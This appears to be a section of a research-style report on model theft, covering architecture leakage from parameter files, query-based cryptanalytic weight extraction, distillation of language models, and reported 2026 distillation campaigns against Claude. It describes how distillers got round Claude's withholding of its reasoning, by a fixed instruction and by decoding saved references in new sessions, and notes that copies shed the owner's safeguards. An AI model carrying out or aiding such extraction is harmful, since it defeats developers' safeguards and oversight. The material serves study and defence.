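*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* points out that choosing an architecture takes expertise and often many rounds of training and adjustment. A thief who steals the architecture skips that work. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a convolutional network's filter sizes, channel numbers and pooling structure all affect its performance and are therefore assets of the owner, like the weights.

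An architecture stolen without its weights is most valuable when the design makes training cheaper. If a new kind of layer halved the computing needed to reach a given quality, a competitor who copied it would save $50 million on a $100 million training run. The competitor would save again on later runs that used the layer, whereas stolen weights lose their value when the owner releases a better model.

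The usual reply is that most owners have no such design, and the two phone apps in the ModelObfuscator experiments apparently didn't. The networks that Liu, Ma and colleagues attacked also include a variant of LeNet-5, a design public since 1998. Language models are harder to judge because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how much is new. The secrecy suggests that the companies think some of it is worth hiding.

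### Reading the design from the parameter file

A parameter file stores each weight matrix as a tensor, a block of numbers with a name and a shape. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the open model whose file sizes appear in the first section, shows how much these give away:

| Tensor | Shape | What a reader learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| model.embed_tokens.weight | 32,768 × 4,096 | vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, width of 4,096 |
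| model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight | 4,096 × 4,096 | this layer uses attention |
| model.layers.0.self_attn.k_proj.weight | 1,024 × 4,096 | four attention heads share each set of keys |
| model.layers.0.mlp.up_proj.weight | 14,336 × 4,096 | the feed-forward part expands to 14,336 |

The layer numbers run from 0 to 31, so the model has 32 layers. The shapes add up to about 7.25 billion parameters, which is consistent with the 14.5 GB size of the published weights.

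The shapes of stolen weight tensors don't reveal every architectural choice. In an experiment in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had to work out from a small transformer's weights what kind of text the transformer had learned from. The instructions list tensors with names like "blocks.0.attn.q.weight" and separately state that each block has six attention heads of width 64 and uses the GELU activation function. The query matrix has 384 rows, which would fit twelve heads of width 32 equally well. A thief without the instructions would have to try the few numbers that divide 384 with a handful of common activation functions, and keep the combination that produces sensible text.

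Renaming the tensors does little to hide how they fit together. Each layer's output has to be as wide as the next layer's input, so a thief can match up most of the unnamed matrices by size. An owner could store all the numbers as one long list, but the program that multiplies them still needs the starting position of each matrix.

### Calculating the parameters from queries

A thief without the parameter file can sometimes calculate the parameters from the network's outputs. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual assumptions: the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input, and sees the raw output scores, which the network computes with 64-bit arithmetic.

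Like the attack that recovered HPNN's key, the method looks for bends in the output, where one unit's sum is zero. For the unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, one such point is at inputs of 2 and 1.2. The attacker moves a little to each side of that point, adds the two outputs and subtracts twice the output in the middle:

f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)

This is zero wherever the network is linear. Moving the first input by 0.1 gives 0.05 + 0 − 0 = 0.05, and moving the second by 0.1 gives 0.1, so the second weight is twice the size of the first. Moving both inputs up and down together gives 0.05 again. It would have given 0.15 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs differ.

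This leaves two possibilities, (0.5, −1) and (−0.5, 1), since both bend in the same place by the same amount. In a whole network, the other units add their own slopes, so the attacker can't look for the flat side and has to find the signs in a separate step. The overall scale doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can make up for it. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the second.

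| Attack | Network | Parameters | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and co-authors, 2020 | handwritten digits | 100,000 | at most about three layers |
| Canales-Martínez and co-authors, 2024 | 8 hidden layers of 256 units, CIFAR-10 | 1.2 million | recovered only the signs |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025 | 8 hidden layers of 8 units, CIFAR-10 | about 25,000 | close match on 73% of inputs |
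| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | one transformer block | 1.05 million | block stands alone |

The 2020 attack took about three million queries and less than an hour of computation. The 1.2 million parameters in the second row do not represent a complete theft, because Canales-Martínez and co-authors assumed that someone had already recovered the magnitude of every weight. Later work showed that the existing method for recovering magnitudes failed in practice beyond the third layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues overcame this limit with the first attack to recover eight layers from queries alone, but the networks they tested had only eight or sixteen units per layer.

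In the newest result, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete transformer block with eight attention heads, a feed-forward part and the usual normalisation steps. At the largest size, they used 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter. Fewer than one query per parameter is enough because each answer contains 256 numbers. The attack first recovers the combined effect of all the attention heads, then the feed-forward part, then the separate heads, and finally adjusts everything to match the block's outputs.

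*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that a main reason earlier attacks of this kind don't work on practical networks is that they rely on 64-bit arithmetic. That obstacle no longer holds for a single block, since the output of Zheng and colleagues' copy was off by less than 1% when the target computed with 16-bit numbers, as many deployed models do.

But the block was synthetic, and the attacker could feed it any list of numbers in place of a token. A customer of a commercial service can send only text, which passes through dozens of blocks before the service returns any output. One block of Mistral-7B has about 218 million parameters, 200 times as many as the synthetic block. Nobody has come close to extracting a whole commercial language model this way, although the earlier attack on OpenAI's models recovered the last layer of two of them.

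### Whether a hidden design protects the numbers

Since these attacks start from a known architecture, hiding it might seem to stop them. Liu, Ma and colleagues showed that for small convolutional networks it doesn't. Existing attacks begin by finding bends and calculating a list of weights for each one, with one entry for every input position. A filter reads only a small patch of the picture, so all the other entries are zero, and the positions of the non-zero ones reveal the design:

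- A list with no zeros comes from a fully connected layer.
- The non-zero entries of a 3 × 3 filter form a 3 × 3 square.
- The smallest distance between two such squares shows how many pixels the filter moves at a time.
- A square cut off at the edge of the picture shows that the network pads the border with zeros.
- The number of different filters is the number of output channels.

Max pooling also leaves traces, because its output bends where two values in a window tie for the largest. The list for such a point is the difference between two shifted copies of one filter.

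Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, even when the network returned only a label. For one network, the full attack with raw scores took about 1.5 million queries and 160 seconds on a server. Finding the architecture took about 17 of those seconds and no queries beyond those the parameter attack needed. The networks were tiny, with two or three convolutional layers, and the most varied one had at most three channels per layer. The paper describes recovering layer widths as settled for fully connected networks.

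Attacks on transformers still assume a known architecture. But a language model's outputs can reveal its width, and the rest of the architecture is often a variation on a public design, so keeping the architecture secret seems to delay an attacker at best.

### Copying the behaviour with a different design

Most thieves don't need the original parameters. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a copy that makes the same predictions may have quite different parameters. Such a copy is enough for a thief who wants the predictions.

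To distil a language model (the teacher), the thief sends it many prompts and trains another model (the student) to give a higher probability to each token of the answers. *SODA* (2026) notes that this needs only the text. The student has normally already had its general training. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues added a second network that learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and trained the student to produce answers that this network mistakes for the teacher's. The student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, became comparable to its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, on a set of chat prompts, with another model grading the answers. Chat answers are easy to imitate, so the result is weak evidence about difficult maths or programming. But the method didn't require GPT-5-Chat's architecture,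 which OpenAI has never published.

Experiments on image classifiers have varied the copy's design directly:

| Experiment | Designs compared | Effect of a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *PRADA* (2018) | simpler and more complex networks than the target | 19 of 20 mismatches made attacks transfer less well |
| *ES Attack* (2020), digits | LeNet-5 and ResNet-18 | no significant loss |
| *ES Attack*, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | some loss |
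| *MISLEADER* (2025), CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121 | clearly lower accuracy |

These results are less contradictory than they seem. *PRADA* measured whether a picture altered to fool the copy also fools the original, which depends on much finer detail than ordinary accuracy does. *ES Attack* attributes its losses to copies smaller than their targets, and recommends a copy at least as large. The targets in *MISLEADER* were trained to resist copying, and its three designs differ more than two sizes of ResNet do. Matching the design therefore helps, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) treats knowledge of the target's design as an advantage that researchers must declare. But *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* notes that copies usually have a different architecture from their targets, and *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) advises thieves to look for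 more complex data and a suitable design rather than a more complicated design.

Encryption, locks, disguised weights and hidden architectures do not prevent distillation, in which a thief trains a copy on the model's answers without reading its parameters or architecture. Even a perfect trusted execution environment would not help, since it returns the same answers. The owner has to keep those answers accurate because customers pay for them. An owner who runs the model as a service can return less information with each answer, make some answers slightly wrong, or refuse suspicious customers, but these defences don't carry over to a model on a customer's own device, where the owner cannot see the queries.

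### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has drawn attention to unauthorised distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies of it, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By September the figures were much higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives these counts:

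| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The main target was Claude's written reasoning, which Anthropic normally withholds or summarises. Alibaba's system made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request. DeepSeek and Moonshot saved an encoded reference to the hidden reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text.

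These numbers are Anthropic's attributions, and they include more than training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had. Anthropic also has an interest in the policy debate, since it argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls.

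The US agencies went further in September and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Some of their details are doubtful. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out months after R1's release in early 2025, so this can only be true of later versions. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

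A distiller still needs computing power. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion, about 1% of the tokens used in a large model's general training. The distiller has to train a capable model first, or start from a public one, and then use the stolen answers to improve it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The estimate can cover only collection that Anthropic detects. Labs also buy transcripts from resellers who log other people's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic can't easily tell those conversations from ordinary use.

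### Uses that need the real parameters

| What the thief wants | Is a copy of the behaviour enough? |
| --- | --- |
| Sell a competing service | usually |
| Improve an existing model | yes |
| Get the full ability at once, without training | no |
| Fool the original with altered inputs | partly, and better with a matching design |
| Check how the original treats a particular person or group | no |
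| Recover private training data from the weights | mostly not |

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) gives a reason for the fifth row. In its experiments on tables of personal data, models close to a seemingly faithful copy differed in how well they served different groups of people. An auditor who studied such a copy could therefore misjudge whether the original was biased.

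The original parameters also contain abilities that the thief never thought to ask about, including some that the owner trained the model not to show. A distilled copy learns mainly from the answers the thief collected, though it can gain other abilities too. Anthropic found that distilling general reasoning also made a model better at biology and hacking, even when the collected exchanges contained little about either. The owner's safeguards do not transfer to such a copy, so a thief who wants an unrestricted model may not need the weights.

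A thief who copies a weight file still has a large advantage, because they have the original model and can run it where the owner sees no queries. Alibaba, by contrast, needed thousands of accounts and months of traffic that Anthropic could see, and ended up with a better version of its own model.
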